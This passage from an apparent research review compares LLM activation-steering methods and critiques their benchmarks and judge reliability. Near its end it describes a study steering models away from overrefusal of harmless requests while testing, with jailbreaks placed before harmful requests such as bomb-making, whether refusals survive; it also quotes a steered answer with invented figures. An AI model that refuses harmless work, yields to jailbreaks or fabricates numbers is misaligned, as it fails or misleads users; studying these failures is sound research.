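Some of the lost accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. Bao and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-32B towards "programming constructs and data structures in code snippets" and asked it for the total of a food delivery order with a 20% fee and a $5 tip. The model replied with a short Python program to calculate the total. Running the program would give the right answer, $29, but the reply doesn't include that number.

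They marked the answer wrong because the model set up the calculation but didn't carry it out. This rule is reasonable for a test of arithmetic but harsh as a measure of damage from steering, since the model understood the problem and expressed the concept, as a good steered answer should. They were more lenient on MMLU, where they accepted an answer that gave the content of the right option without its letter.

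This rule could explain much of the accuracy lost under prompt-only steering. About a quarter of AxBench's concepts concern code. If the 50 concepts had the same mix, and every code vector always made the model write a program without a final number, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy would fall from 93% to about 70% even if the model lost no ability. Its actual accuracy under prompt-only steering was 68.4%. The true effect of the rule is probably smaller, because responses to these problems often left out the concept under prompt-only steering. The rule also can't explain more than a fraction of the fall to 8.6% under full-sequence steering. Separate results for text and code concepts, or a version of the test that runs the programs, would show how much of the prompt-only loss is a real loss of ability.

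### Long prompts

With five worked examples, the arithmetic prompts run to about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 20 for an ordinary AxBench prompt. Bao and colleagues therefore also used the solutions to test steering on longer prompts. The vectors below use the language-modelling loss:

| | Gemma-2-9B, full-sequence | Gemma-2-9B, prompt-only | Qwen2.5-32B, full-sequence | Qwen2.5-32B, prompt-only |
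|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 0.956 | 0.506 | 1.024 | 1.016 |
| Instruct score | 1.320 | 1.968 | 1.185 | 1.912 |
| Overall score | 0.640 | 0.489 | 0.749 | 1.036 |
| Correct solutions | 8.6% | 68.4% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt-only vectors express the concept about half as strongly as the full-sequence ones, and on Gemma-2-2B the gap is wider. This is expected if four steered tokens compete with a thousand others for attention. The worked examples also show the model how to answer without the concept. Both problems affect a full-sequence vector less because it acts directly on each new token.

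On Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vectors keep their strength and have a clearly higher overall score. Bao and colleagues credit the model's greater size and ability. That is plausible, but Qwen2.5-32B also has a different model family, template and default system prompt, so results from a single large model can't isolate the cause. Prompting scores higher overall than both kinds of vector on these problems, with 1.333 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.472 on Qwen2.5-32B.

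On the Gemma models, prompt-only steering preserves arithmetic performance at least partly because it induces the concept less strongly. On Qwen2.5-32B, however, the model solves almost twelve times as many arithmetic problems with prompt-only steering, even though both kinds of vector induce the concept equally strongly.

### Prompts that ask for the concept to be left out

To test steering when a user's request conflicts with the vector, Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each AlpacaEval instruction to include a request to avoid the concept. Prompting almost stopped working on all three models. Full-sequence vectors kept most of their usual score, and prompt-only vectors kept somewhat more than half.

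The difference fits the way each method works. A contrary instruction and a prompt-only vector both affect the answer mainly through attention to the prompt, so the instruction can counteract the vector. But the user can't remove a vector that the developer adds to every generated token.

Whether this resistance is good depends on whether the developer or the user should have the final say. It helps a developer who needs a behaviour to persist despite attempts to override it. But when a user has an ordinary reason to avoid a subject, a high score means the model didn't follow part of the request.

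### Is the trade-off really better?

Bao and colleagues conclude that prompt-only steering offers a better balance between capability and resistance to contrary instructions. To check whether a weaker full-sequence vector would do as well, they reduced its factor to 80% and 50% of the trained value. On Gemma-2-9B with the language-modelling loss, the results were:

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | Overall score, contrary prompts |
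|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence, full factor | 8.6% | 54.2% | 0.791 |
| Full-sequence, 80% | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.328 |
| Full-sequence, 50% | 75.2% | 71.4% | 0.124 |
| Prompt-only | 68.4% | 55.4% | 0.582 |
| Prompting | 88.6% | 62.1% | 0.080 |

Halving the factor restores most of the model's arithmetic ability, and the weakened vector then does better than the prompt-only vector on both capability tests, but its steering score drops to only 0.124. If the steering needs to resist contrary instructions, prompt-only steering is clearly the better compromise.

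But that score comes from prompts that tell the model to leave the concept out, and Bao and colleagues give no scores at reduced factors for ordinary prompts. Scores on the two kinds of prompt can differ greatly. Prompting, for example, scores 0.080 on the contrary prompts and 1.075 on ordinary ones. A model steered at half strength would probably express the concept less often than at full strength, but its score on ordinary prompts could be 0.3 or 0.7, and the conclusion for everyday use depends on that score.

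The missing comparison would take little extra work, because they had already generated solutions to the arithmetic problems at the reduced factors to measure accuracy. Grading those same solutions for the concept would show how much accuracy each method keeps at a given concept score. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses a similar design for models with compressed weights, comparing capability at a matched behavioural effect.

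The best existing evidence for ordinary use comes from Qwen2.5-32B, where the full-sequence vector had a concept score of 1.024 with 6.6% accuracy, and the other vector had a concept score of 1.016 with 78.2% accuracy. The full-sequence vector reached a similar accuracy, 82.0%, only at half strength, where it probably induces the concept less strongly. The advantage in ordinary use remains unproven for the Gemma models.

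Prompting is harder to beat. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on AxBench concepts with the two Gemma-2 models. It varied each method's strength and plotted its concept score against an average of eleven side effects, including losses in mathematics and knowledge. Side effects generally grew with the concept score, and no activation-steering method beat prompting on one measure without doing worse on the other.

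*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as steering with a different strength at each token, and trains an intervention to imitate it. This method, one of the strongest tested, raised the concept score by 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B but had larger side effects than prompting.

Yang and colleagues didn't include prompt-only vectors in their comparison. The closest method they tested is probably LoReFT, which usually edits only prompt tokens. On Gemma-2-2B with 50 text concepts, LoReFT raised the concept score by 1.207 and lowered fluency by 0.038, while RePS vectors raised the concept score by 0.919 and lowered fluency by 0.169. This agrees with the idea that steering the prompt alone does less harm, though the two methods differ in more than which tokens they edit.

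### A case study of attention

Bao and colleagues looked for the source of the damage in the model's attention weights. They used one concept, "references to specific dates and publication information", and one instruction, "How can I make a cake?", and gave Gemma-2-2B the same opening words of an answer in each condition. They compared the eight attention heads of layer 11, the first layer the vector can affect.

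With full-sequence steering, tokens attended heavily to the marker at the start of the text, and on three of the heads the model almost stopped attending to the instruction. With prompt-only steering, the attention weights stayed close to those of the unsteered model, and on most heads the closing template tokens attended more to the instruction than they did without steering.

One possible mechanism is normalisation. Each layer rescales activations to a standard size before attention, so adding a large vector shrinks the original content. If an activation has length 100 and the vector adds 200 at a right angle to it, the total length is about 224, and after rescaling the original content is 45% of the size it would have been without the vector. Full-sequence steering does this to every word of the instruction and the answer, while prompt-only steering does it only to four template tokens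 that carry little content.

The case study is only an illustration, since it covers one concept, one instruction and one layer, and it doesn't show that the changes in attention cause the wrong answers. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) offers better evidence for that link. It introduces a steering method designed to preserve attention. On Llama-3.1-8B, this was the only steering method tested that avoided a large loss on capability tests, including GSM8K. Those experiments steered traits such as power-seeking, so the result may not carry over to concepts like dates or biochemistry.

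### Running cost

Adding a precomputed vector takes one addition per entry, or 4,096 operations per token in Llama-2-7B. For a 20-token request and a 128-token answer, full-sequence steering takes about 606,000 operations and prompt-only steering about 16,000. The difference is about 0.00003% of the roughly 1.9 trillion operations the model performs for the same request, although Bao and colleagues correctly present it as a 37-fold reduction in steering operations.

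A steering prompt adds proportionally much more computation to short requests. Theirs average about 100 tokens, which makes prefill take about six times as much computation for a 20-token request and raises the total by roughly two thirds. The added share shrinks as the context grows, falling by their estimate to 0.77% of prefill when the prompt is 16,000 tokens long. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) makes the same point about memory, estimating that a 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5% of the KV cache in a 4,096-token context. For long conversations, saving computation is therefore a weak reason to prefer vectors to a prompt, especially since vectors also need extra files and changes to the software that runs the model.

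## Producing a steering vector from the concept's description

Each trained vector described so far needs its own examples and training run. A developer can instead train a second network once, on thousands of concepts, then use it to turn the description of a new concept into an intervention.

Researchers test such a network on held-in concepts, which appear in its training data but are paired with new instructions in the test, and on held-out concepts, which are absent from the training data. A network could do well on held-in concepts by memorising one vector per description, so only held-out scores show whether it can handle new descriptions. Prompting is the natural baseline because it also needs only the description.

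### How HyperSteer works

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, built a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output serves as a component of another network. It starts as a copy of the model it will steer, without the last few layers. The copy keeps 22 of 26 layers for Gemma-2-2B and 34 of 42 for Gemma-2-9B. To produce a vector:

1. The copy processes the description, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations", as ordinary text.
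2. A small feed-forward network converts the last token's final activation into a vector as wide as the steered model.
3. The program adds that vector to every token's activation at layer 20 of the original model.

The three versions of HyperSteer differ in what information they receive about the user's instruction. The no-context version receives only the concept's description, while the in-context version receives the description followed by the instruction. The cross-attention version receives the description as text and has an extra attention step in each layer that uses the original model's layer-20 activations for the instruction.

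Only the no-context version produces a fixed vector that a developer can store and reuse. The other two produce a new vector for each request and add it at every token of that request.

Sun and colleagues trained all three versions with the language-modelling loss. The gradient passes back through the frozen model into the copy, whose weights do change. The training data covered about 16,000 concepts with 72 answers each, or roughly 1.15 million examples. For the no-context version, they also tried training the network to reproduce ReFT-r1 vectors, AxBench's trained directions. With Δ for the network's output and Δ* for the ReFT-r1 vector, that loss is

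1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖².

On a test of ten held-out concepts, the reconstruction loss scored 0.375 and the language-modelling loss 0.340, which is too close to separate them.

The main results use 500 held-in and 500 held-out concepts:

| | Gemma-2-2B, held-in | Gemma-2-2B, held-out | Gemma-2-9B, held-in | Gemma-2-9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
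| In context | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The cross-attention version of HyperSteer matches prompting on held-in concepts but trails it by about 0.15 on held-out ones. Prompting itself scores slightly higher on the held-out concepts, so they aren't harder in general. Sun and colleagues describe HyperSteer as on par with prompting, but this is true only for concepts it was trained on.

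Access to the instruction clearly helps, but it's less clear why. For a given concept, the cross-attention version produces vectors that point in similar directions whatever the instruction. If their differences matter little, a developer could average them into one reusable vector, though Sun and colleagues didn't try this.

### What more training concepts buy

Each doubling of the number of training concepts raises the held-out score by about the same amount. Sun and colleagues tested training sets from 10 concepts up to the full 16,000.

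They also measured how much computation HyperSteer needs to reach the same loss as ReFT-r1 on ten held-in concepts. Training one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion operations. For HyperSteer trained on c concepts, their fitted curve gives, in trillions of operations per concept,

88 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034c).

| Training concepts | HyperSteer, per concept | ReFT-r1, per concept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,558 | 666 |
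| 284 | 667 | 666 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 666 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 666 |

HyperSteer uses less compute per concept than ReFT-r1 from about 284 concepts onward, but a developer has to complete the whole training run first. Training on 16,000 concepts takes as much compute as training about 2,100 ReFT-r1 vectors, so someone who needs 50 vectors would use less compute by training them one by one. The curve also doesn't show how much compute it takes to reach a given score on held-out concepts.

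### FLAS replaces the vector with a series of moves

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, developed FLAS, which no longer produces a vector at all. A small network, about the size of one layer of the steered model, receives a token's current activation h, the description c and a time t, and outputs a velocity v(h, t, c). The program moves the activation a little way along that velocity, recomputes the velocity at the new position, and repeats. With three steps and a total flow time T, each step is

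h ← h + (T/3) × v(h, t, c).

The velocity varies with the activation, the step and the earlier tokens. The total changes at two different tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. If the velocity were constant, three steps at T = 2 would add 2v, which is ordinary steering with a factor of 2.

Jin and colleagues trained FLAS with the language-modelling loss on the same pool of about 16,000 concepts, holding out 500. They drew T at random between 0.5 and 2 at each step, much as factor sampling does. They also penalised the network when its velocities for different concepts pointed the same way. Without this penalty, the held-out score on Gemma-2-2B fell from 1.015 to 0.932.

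| | Gemma-2-2B, held-in | Gemma-2-2B, held-out | Gemma-2-9B, held-in | Gemma-2-9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

With the smaller model, FLAS scores almost as high on held-out concepts as on training concepts. It gets these scores with T = 2 for every concept, without searching for a value. Its held-out score rose with every increase in the number of training concepts, and passed the score for prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts.

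The comparison with prompting is less exact than it looks in the table. AxBench's held-out list isn't public, so Jin and colleagues drew their own 100 concepts and copied the prompting scores from the HyperSteer paper. They also allowed answers of up to 256 tokens, twice AxBench's limit, and the RePS paper found that prompting benefits from longer answers. FLAS's lead of 0.253 on Gemma-2-2B is probably too large for these differences to explain, but its lead of 0.022 on Gemma-2-9B is about the size of the standard error of its score.

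Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering needs curved paths of several steps. FLAS scored 0.837 on held-out concepts with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and further steps did not reliably improve the score. But taking three steps also means running the network three times, so the gain could come from the extra computation rather than the curved path. A one-step version with three stacked networks would use as much computation without a curved path, but they stacked networks only in the three-step version.

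### Other successors

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a flow, but trains it on a different task. It mixes a real activation a₁ with random noise a₀, giving (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁, and trains a network to predict a₁ − a₀ from the mixture and a description of the text. To steer, it runs the flow backwards until the activation is partly noise, then forwards under the new description. The network therefore learns what activations look like when a concept is present. This method has the same weakness as reading directions from activations, because neither takes into account what the language model writes after the change.

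On Llama-3.2-1B, UniSteer scored 0.36, and LoReFT, which was trained on the tested concepts, scored 0.42. UniSteer scored higher than LoReFT on Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.74 against 0.56) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.68 against 0.60). The test covered only ten concepts, so none of these gaps is convincing. Shi and colleagues drew their concept data mainly from AxBench's list of 500 and don't describe a held-out split, so the scores don't show that UniSteer can handle new concepts. They also tuned the strength of the description's influence separately for each model.

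Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, trained one set of low-rank changes to a model's attention weights, using preference pairs from thousands of concepts. The changes are the same for every concept, so the description has to reach the model through its input. This is closer to fine-tuning a model to obey steering prompts than to generating a vector. On concepts kept out of training, it beat prompting on all six models:

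| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSteer | 1.51 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| Prompting | 1.05 | 1.24 | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.53 |

These numbers can't be compared directly with FLAS's much lower ones, because they match the harmonic mean of each method's average grades, which is usually higher than the AxBench score. Prompting on Gemma-2-2B, for example, scores 1.05 by this measure but about 0.7 in AxBench. Only the gaps within the table are informative, and the gap nearly disappears on Qwen3-4B. That result also casts doubt on FLAS's score of 0.960 on Qwen3-4B, which Jin and colleagues compare only with prompting on Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model.

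*DIAL* (2026) does without example answers. It trains a small adapter to imitate the same model with the description in its prompt, at several strengths. The target probability of each next token is proportional to

p(without the prompt)^(1−α) × p(with the prompt)^α.

Suppose "bet" is a hundredth as likely as "mix" without the prompt and equally likely with it. At α = 0.5 the target makes "bet" a tenth as likely as "mix", and at α = 2 it makes "bet" a hundred times as likely. HyperSteer, FLAS and UniSteer never train on such intermediate strengths, which is *DIAL*'s main criticism of them. The adapter computes a new direction at every token and leaves an activation alone if its component along that direction is already high enough. It has 20.6 million trained parameters, and Gemma-2-9B runs at 96–99% of its normal speed with it.

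*HyperTransport* (2026) applies the same general idea, one network that maps any concept to an intervention, to image generators.

### Compared with 72 examples or a prompt

All the scores below are for layer 20. The trained vectors' scores come from concepts they were trained on, since they have no other kind, and the rest are held-out scores:

| Method | Needed for a new concept | Extra work while answering | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
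|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 vector | 72 answers with the concept, training | One addition per token | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | 72 pairs of answers, training | One addition per token | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer, no context | One run of the second network | One addition per token | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | One run per request | Prefill takes 3.2–3.5 times as long | 0.608 | 0.934 |
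| FLAS | A pass through two layers | Each token takes 1.4–1.5 times as long | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | A prompt from GPT-4o-mini | About 100 more prompt tokens | 0.762 | 1.091 |

On Gemma-2-9B, a fixed vector generated from the description alone does as well as a ReFT-r1 vector trained on 72 examples, but much worse than a RePS vector. The cross-attention version does about as well as RePS at this layer. On Gemma-2-2B, however, RePS reached 0.756 at layer 10, where Sun and colleagues didn't test HyperSteer.

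Jin and colleagues found that generating a 128-token answer on Gemma-2-2B takes about 4% longer with HyperSteer and 52% longer with FLAS. They expect better software to cut FLAS's delay by about half. However, HyperSteer has to keep a second network in memory that is about as large as the model it steers. For Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer trains 2.6 billion parameters, while FLAS trains 98 million.

Skipping the 72 examples saves little, since the examples cost less than a cent per concept in AxBench and training takes minutes. A generator is mainly useful when a user wants to type a description and see its effect immediately, which a prompt also allows.

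Yang and colleagues tested HyperSteer and FLAS alongside the simplest possible prompt, a fixed sentence that tells the model to include content related to the description. The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B on 50 text concepts. The last column is the share of the gain in overall score that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish:

| Method | Concept gain | Instruct loss | Fluency loss | Kept in other languages |
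|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 100% |
| Description in a fixed sentence | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 98% |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 57% |
| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 | 43% |
| RePS vector | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 | 57% |

Pasting the description into a fixed sentence works about as well as HyperSteer and reduces fluency less. FLAS expresses the concept most strongly but reduces relevance the most. HyperSteer and FLAS were both trained on the concepts tested here, which should have helped them. But Yang and colleagues used 500 training concepts instead of 16,000 and cut HyperSteer's second network to four layers, so the full versions might do better.

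Both generators do worse in other languages, but in different ways. HyperSteer's concept gain stays at 0.80, while its instruct loss doubles and its fluency loss nearly triples, a pattern similar to that of RePS. FLAS's concept gain falls from 1.06 to 0.47. FLAS computes its changes from the activations, so it may work less well on activations unlike those in its training data.

### Vague, ambiguous and code-related descriptions

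Many AxBench descriptions would make poor instructions for a person. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that this is because they describe sparse autoencoder features rather than define behaviours. The ten held-out concepts that Sun and colleagues examined closely include "specific identifiers or entries in a structured data format" and "proper nouns and names". Neither they nor Jin and colleagues report separate scores for vague or code-related concepts, so the evidence is limited to examples.

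Jin and colleagues chose three cases in which FLAS succeeded and prompting failed, all with loosely worded concepts. For the concept "numbers and their related formatting in data representation", they asked Gemma-2-2B how to care for a wooden table. With FLAS, the model gave numbered tasks, intervals in weeks and a humidity range of 30–50%, and the judge gave the answer a concept score of 2. The prompted model only compared cleaning a table to a number's precise digits and scored 0.

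The second case shows that satisfying a vague description can make an answer worse. The concept was "numerical references or identifiers", and the question was why city dwellers can't see the stars. With FLAS, the model stated that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky, attributed the figure to a US government agency, and added that rural areas "might exhibit 75 stars". This answer scored 1.2. The prompted model gave a sensible account of light pollution without such figures and scored 0. Jin and colleagues write that FLAS preserved the scientific content, but the numbers look invented, and the answer that scored 0 would serve a user better.

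A description of punctuation in code, such as "end-of-comment markers", poses a different problem because it doesn't contain the symbols. A generator must already have learned which symbols the words refer to, whereas example answers would include them. Even examples may not be enough, since one of Bao and colleagues' trained vectors scored 0 on the end-of-comment concept. HyperSteer did induce formatting in one answer that Sun and colleagues count as a success, turning a pasta recipe into labelled fields inside curly braces.

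Examples should also help when a description is ambiguous. If a developer asks for "references to Java", 72 answers about the island would rule out the programming language, while a generator given only the description has no way to tell which is meant. AxBench can't measure this advantage because GPT-4o-mini both writes the examples and judges the results from the same description. The examples contain only GPT-4o-mini's own interpretation of the description, which a generator trained on thousands of such examples can learn to imitate.

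Held-out concepts may also closely resemble concepts used in training. Jin and colleagues picked theirs at random from a pool with many similar descriptions. Their third case concerns "phrases indicating time indicators or duration", and one of Sun and colleagues' held-out concepts is "instances of specific time references or moments within the text". Training a network on one would make the other easier. Holding out whole subjects, such as time or law, would be a harder test of whether a generator can work from a description alone.

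## How far the steering scores can be trusted

The overall score averages the grades that one language model gives to short answers on a fixed list of concepts. It measures good steering only if that model grades correctly, the three grades cover everything that matters about the answer, the length limit affects all methods equally, and the concepts are fair tests.

### GPT-4o-mini as writer and judge

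In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the training answers, writes the steering prompts and grades the results. According to Wu and colleagues, either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote most of the feature descriptions from which they drew the concepts. A misreading of a concept can therefore affect the whole benchmark without causing any visible disagreement. For example, one AxBench concept is "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". If the underlying feature responds to the root of a tree diagram but GPT-4o-mini interprets the description as square roots, the examples and the grades will match each other and both be wrong about the feature.

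The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also favour its own style. In the training answers that Wu and colleagues print in the RePS paper, GPT-4o-mini mostly expresses a concept through comparisons: a fixed asset "can be likened to" a protein, and a noble house is "akin to" a table-game strategy. A vector trained on 72 such answers learns this habit along with the concept, which may make the concept easier for the judge to recognise. Sparse autoencoder directions don't have this advantage because they don't come from these answers.

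Familiar style can't explain the main rankings, though. The difference in means and the linear probe use the same training answers as the trained vectors and still score poorly. Prompting, which doesn't train on those answers, beats the trained vectors on Gemma-2-9B. A preference for familiar style could still inflate trained vectors' lead over untrained ones.

AxBench also partially checks the concept grade. In the detection test, Wu and colleagues gave the judge texts they had already labelled as containing the concept or not, and measured how well its grades separated the two groups. The average AUROC was 0.929. Because there are only three possible grades, many pairs of texts tie, and each tie counts as half. If the judge gave a 0 to every text without the concept and to a share m of the texts with it, the AUROC would be 1 − m/2. A value of 0.929 would then mean that the judge missed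 the concept in about 14% of the texts that contained it.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts meant to contain the concept, and counting words did almost as well, at 0.914. The check also covers only one of the three grades. On the other hand, some of the apparent mistakes may be wrong labels, since GPT-4o-mini doesn't always include a concept when asked.

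The fluency grade is harder to interpret. When Bao and colleagues prompted three models to bring concepts into arithmetic solutions, fluency averaged between 1.17 and 1.27 out of 2. The judge's instructions define a 1 as having noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, so the judge apparently found such problems in most of these answers. Either the concepts made the writing awkward or the judge is strict about ordinary prose. Grading the same models' unsteered solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

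### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

The scores are fairly repeatable. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues repeated two training set-ups three times each with different random seeds, because they were choosing settings on only three concepts. The best scores of the repeated runs differed by at most 0.05. The steering prompts that Bao and colleagues generated for Gemma-2-9B scored 1.079, close to the 1.075 in AxBench. They set the judge's temperature to 0.01, which makes its grades nearly deterministic, whereas AxBench used the default of 1.0. The extra randomness in AxBench evidently averages out over many answers.

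Repetition reveals only random errors. If a judge always made the mistake Jørgensen and Hansen noticed, giving a 0 to an answer that contained the topic, its scores would still be stable.

Regrading saved answers with a second judge would be a better test, because only the judge would change. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, but they changed too much else to isolate its effect. The 2,500 answers behind one AxBench score take 7,500 judge calls, which cost roughly $1 with GPT-4o-mini. Even a judge 20 times as expensive would cost about $20. Asking people to grade a few hundred of the same answers would take more effort, but it would show whether the grades match what readers notice.

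### What longer answers do to the score

AxBench cuts off answers after 128 tokens. The judge's prompts partly allow for this by describing the answer as a "sentence fragment" and instructing the judge to ignore completeness when grading fluency. Even so, the same method can score differently when its answers are longer.

Wu and colleagues tested this for the RePS paper by prompting Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models to include the three concepts from their development set, under several length limits. Scores kept rising with the limit for almost every model, and the average was highest at 768 tokens. Vectors trained on answers without the marker that shows where an answer ends also scored highly, which Wu and colleagues suggest "might be an artifact" of judges preferring longer answers.

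A judge with no preference for length could still correctly give longer answers higher concept grades, because longer answers have more chances to include the concept. Suppose a prompted model has a 50% chance of bringing in the concept in each stretch of 128 tokens. A 128-token answer then contains it half the time, while a 768-token answer contains it 98% of the time.

Bao and colleagues say more firmly that the judge tends to favour long answers, and cite their arithmetic results, where they allowed up to 512 tokens. Their scores don't support this well. The table compares overall scores on ordinary AxBench instructions, with the 128-token limit, and on the arithmetic problems. The vectors use the language-modelling loss:

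| Method | Gemma-2-2B, 128 / 512 | Gemma-2-9B, 128 / 512 | Qwen2.5-32B, 128 / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 / 1.029 | 1.075 / 1.333 | 1.060 / 1.472 |
| Full-sequence vector | 0.736 / 0.657 | 0.821 / 0.640 | 0.919 / 0.749 |
| Prompt-only vector | 0.758 / 0.362 | 0.859 / 0.489 | 1.049 / 1.036 |

Prompting scored higher with the longer limit, but every vector scored lower, including those trained with the preference loss. The two tests also differ in task and prompt length, so the table can't isolate the effect of answer length. It suggests that any tendency for longer answers to score higher is too weak to outweigh those other differences.

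A cleaner test would grade each 768-token answer twice, once in full and once cut to its first 128 tokens. If the first 128 tokens already expressed the concept well but the full answer still got a higher grade, the judge would be rewarding length itself.

Until someone measures this, scores from papers with different token limits aren't comparable, even for the same model. Using the same limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can suit one method better than another. At 768 tokens, the limit that suited prompting best, prompting beat RePS vectors by 0.256 on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model and by 0.278 on the 27-billion-parameter one. The gaps might be smaller with a shorter limit.

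### Concepts that score zero

AxBench's concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which tend to be about individual words and symbols. Some are strange to ask for in a general answer. Bao and colleagues list the ten concepts on which their prompt-only vectors, trained with the language-modelling loss, scored lowest on Gemma-2-2B. Seven had an overall score of 0, including "end-of-comment markers in code", "programming constructs related to range definitions or loops" and "numerical values and their relationships". The other three scored 0.10.

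All ten concepts concern code or mathematics, though only about a third of the concepts on that list do. If the type of concept made no difference, the chance of all ten doing so would be 0.336¹⁰, or about 1 in 55,000. The cause of the failure could be the vectors, the descriptions or the test.

A model could in principle pass this test. An end-of-comment marker, such as "*/", closes a comment in languages like C and Java. If asked which herbs to dry, a model could write its advice as comments in a short program, which would be awkward but on topic. For "underscore characters in variable and function names or parameters", the average concept grade was 0.20 although the overall score was 0. The vector therefore produced underscores at least once, but only in answers that failed on relevance or fluency.

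The training examples are a more likely source of trouble. Wu and colleagues took their programming instructions from a collection of Python exercises. An ordinary Python comment starts with "#" and stops at the end of the line, so it has no closing marker, and GPT-4o-mini had to add one to answers where it didn't belong. Two other concepts, about web-page markup and JavaScript, fit Python exercises almost as badly.

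Loops have the opposite problem, because they are so common in Python that the unsteered model would often write one anyway. Since the target words are already likely, the language-modelling loss does little to train the vector to promote them. Nothing in this training requires the vector to bring a loop into an answer about herbs. A vector for numerical values has the same problem, because it is trained on mathematics problems, whose answers are full of numbers.

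Some results in the RePS paper fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues used vectors to suppress 20 simple rules on Gemma-3-12B. The vectors worked well for rules that a model rarely follows by itself, such as answering in another language or using emojis, but less well for common features such as the past tense, the passive voice and blank lines between paragraphs. They suggest that unusual behaviour gives the vector more to learn from.

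They also found that AxBench scores differ widely between text, code and mathematics, which they attribute to the mismatch between training and test instructions. That would explain why a trained vector fails on a code concept even when the description is clear.

Vague concept descriptions are a separate problem. The vector for "numerical values and their relationships" got a concept grade of 0 on all ten everyday questions, even though ten such answers would normally include a few quantities or dates. The judge may have given credit only for explicit relationships between numbers, which the description doesn't clearly require.

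The evidence therefore suggests that the zeros come mainly from the training data and partly from the descriptions. Prompting's scores on the same ten concepts would help check this, because high scores would show that good answers are possible. Training new vectors on general instructions would then show whether the examples were at fault. A zero is still a failure for a developer who relies on automatically generated examples, but it is weak evidence of what a vector could do with better ones.

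### How the choice of concepts affects the average

Raising all ten of those concepts to the vectors' mean score of 0.758 would add only 0.015 to the average. The difference between concept types affects the average more. A method that scores 0.95 on text concepts and 0.40 on code and mathematics would average about 0.77 on AxBench's mixture, about 0.18 lower than on a list of text concepts alone.

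Changing the kind of concept can also reverse a ranking. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues tested suppression both on AxBench concepts and on their 20 rules, with instructions rewritten to ask for the unwanted behaviour. The scores below are for a prompt placed before the user's message and for RePS vectors:

| | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts, prompt | 1.297 | 1.258 |
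| AxBench concepts, vector | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Simple rules, prompt | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| Simple rules, vector | 1.104 | 0.960 |

The prompt scores higher than the vectors on AxBench concepts but lower on the rules. The change in what was tested could have caused this reversal, but so could the change in grading, since GPT-4o-mini graded the AxBench concepts and short programs checked the rules. A benchmark's designers choose both what to test and how to grade it, and neither the list of concepts nor the list of rules is obviously the right one.

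The AxBench lists are large and give stable results. Prompting scored almost the same on both lists for Gemma-2-9B, so a third list drawn in the same way would probably give similar scores. This is a good reason to trust the average for automatically described features, but not for concepts that developers would choose themselves.

### Changes that the three grades miss

A steered answer can contain the concept, stay on topic and read well while something else about the model has changed. The large losses in arithmetic under full-sequence steering are one example. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026), call the absence of such side effects specificity and divide it into three parts:

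- General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
- Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives unusual or hostile prompts.

One paper checked whether a dozen earlier papers had tested three properties of steering, including coherence and robust specificity. It found no earlier work that tested robust specificity. It credits AxBench with testing only coherence, and the RePS and HyperSteer papers with testing none of the three. This is slightly harsh on RePS and HyperSteer, because both papers use AxBench's fluency grade.

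Their own experiment concerns overrefusal, where a model rejects a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it resembles a harmful one. They steered four models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters to accept such harmless requests. The related behaviour they wanted to preserve was refusing harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. To test robustness, they put jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training, in front of the harmful requests.

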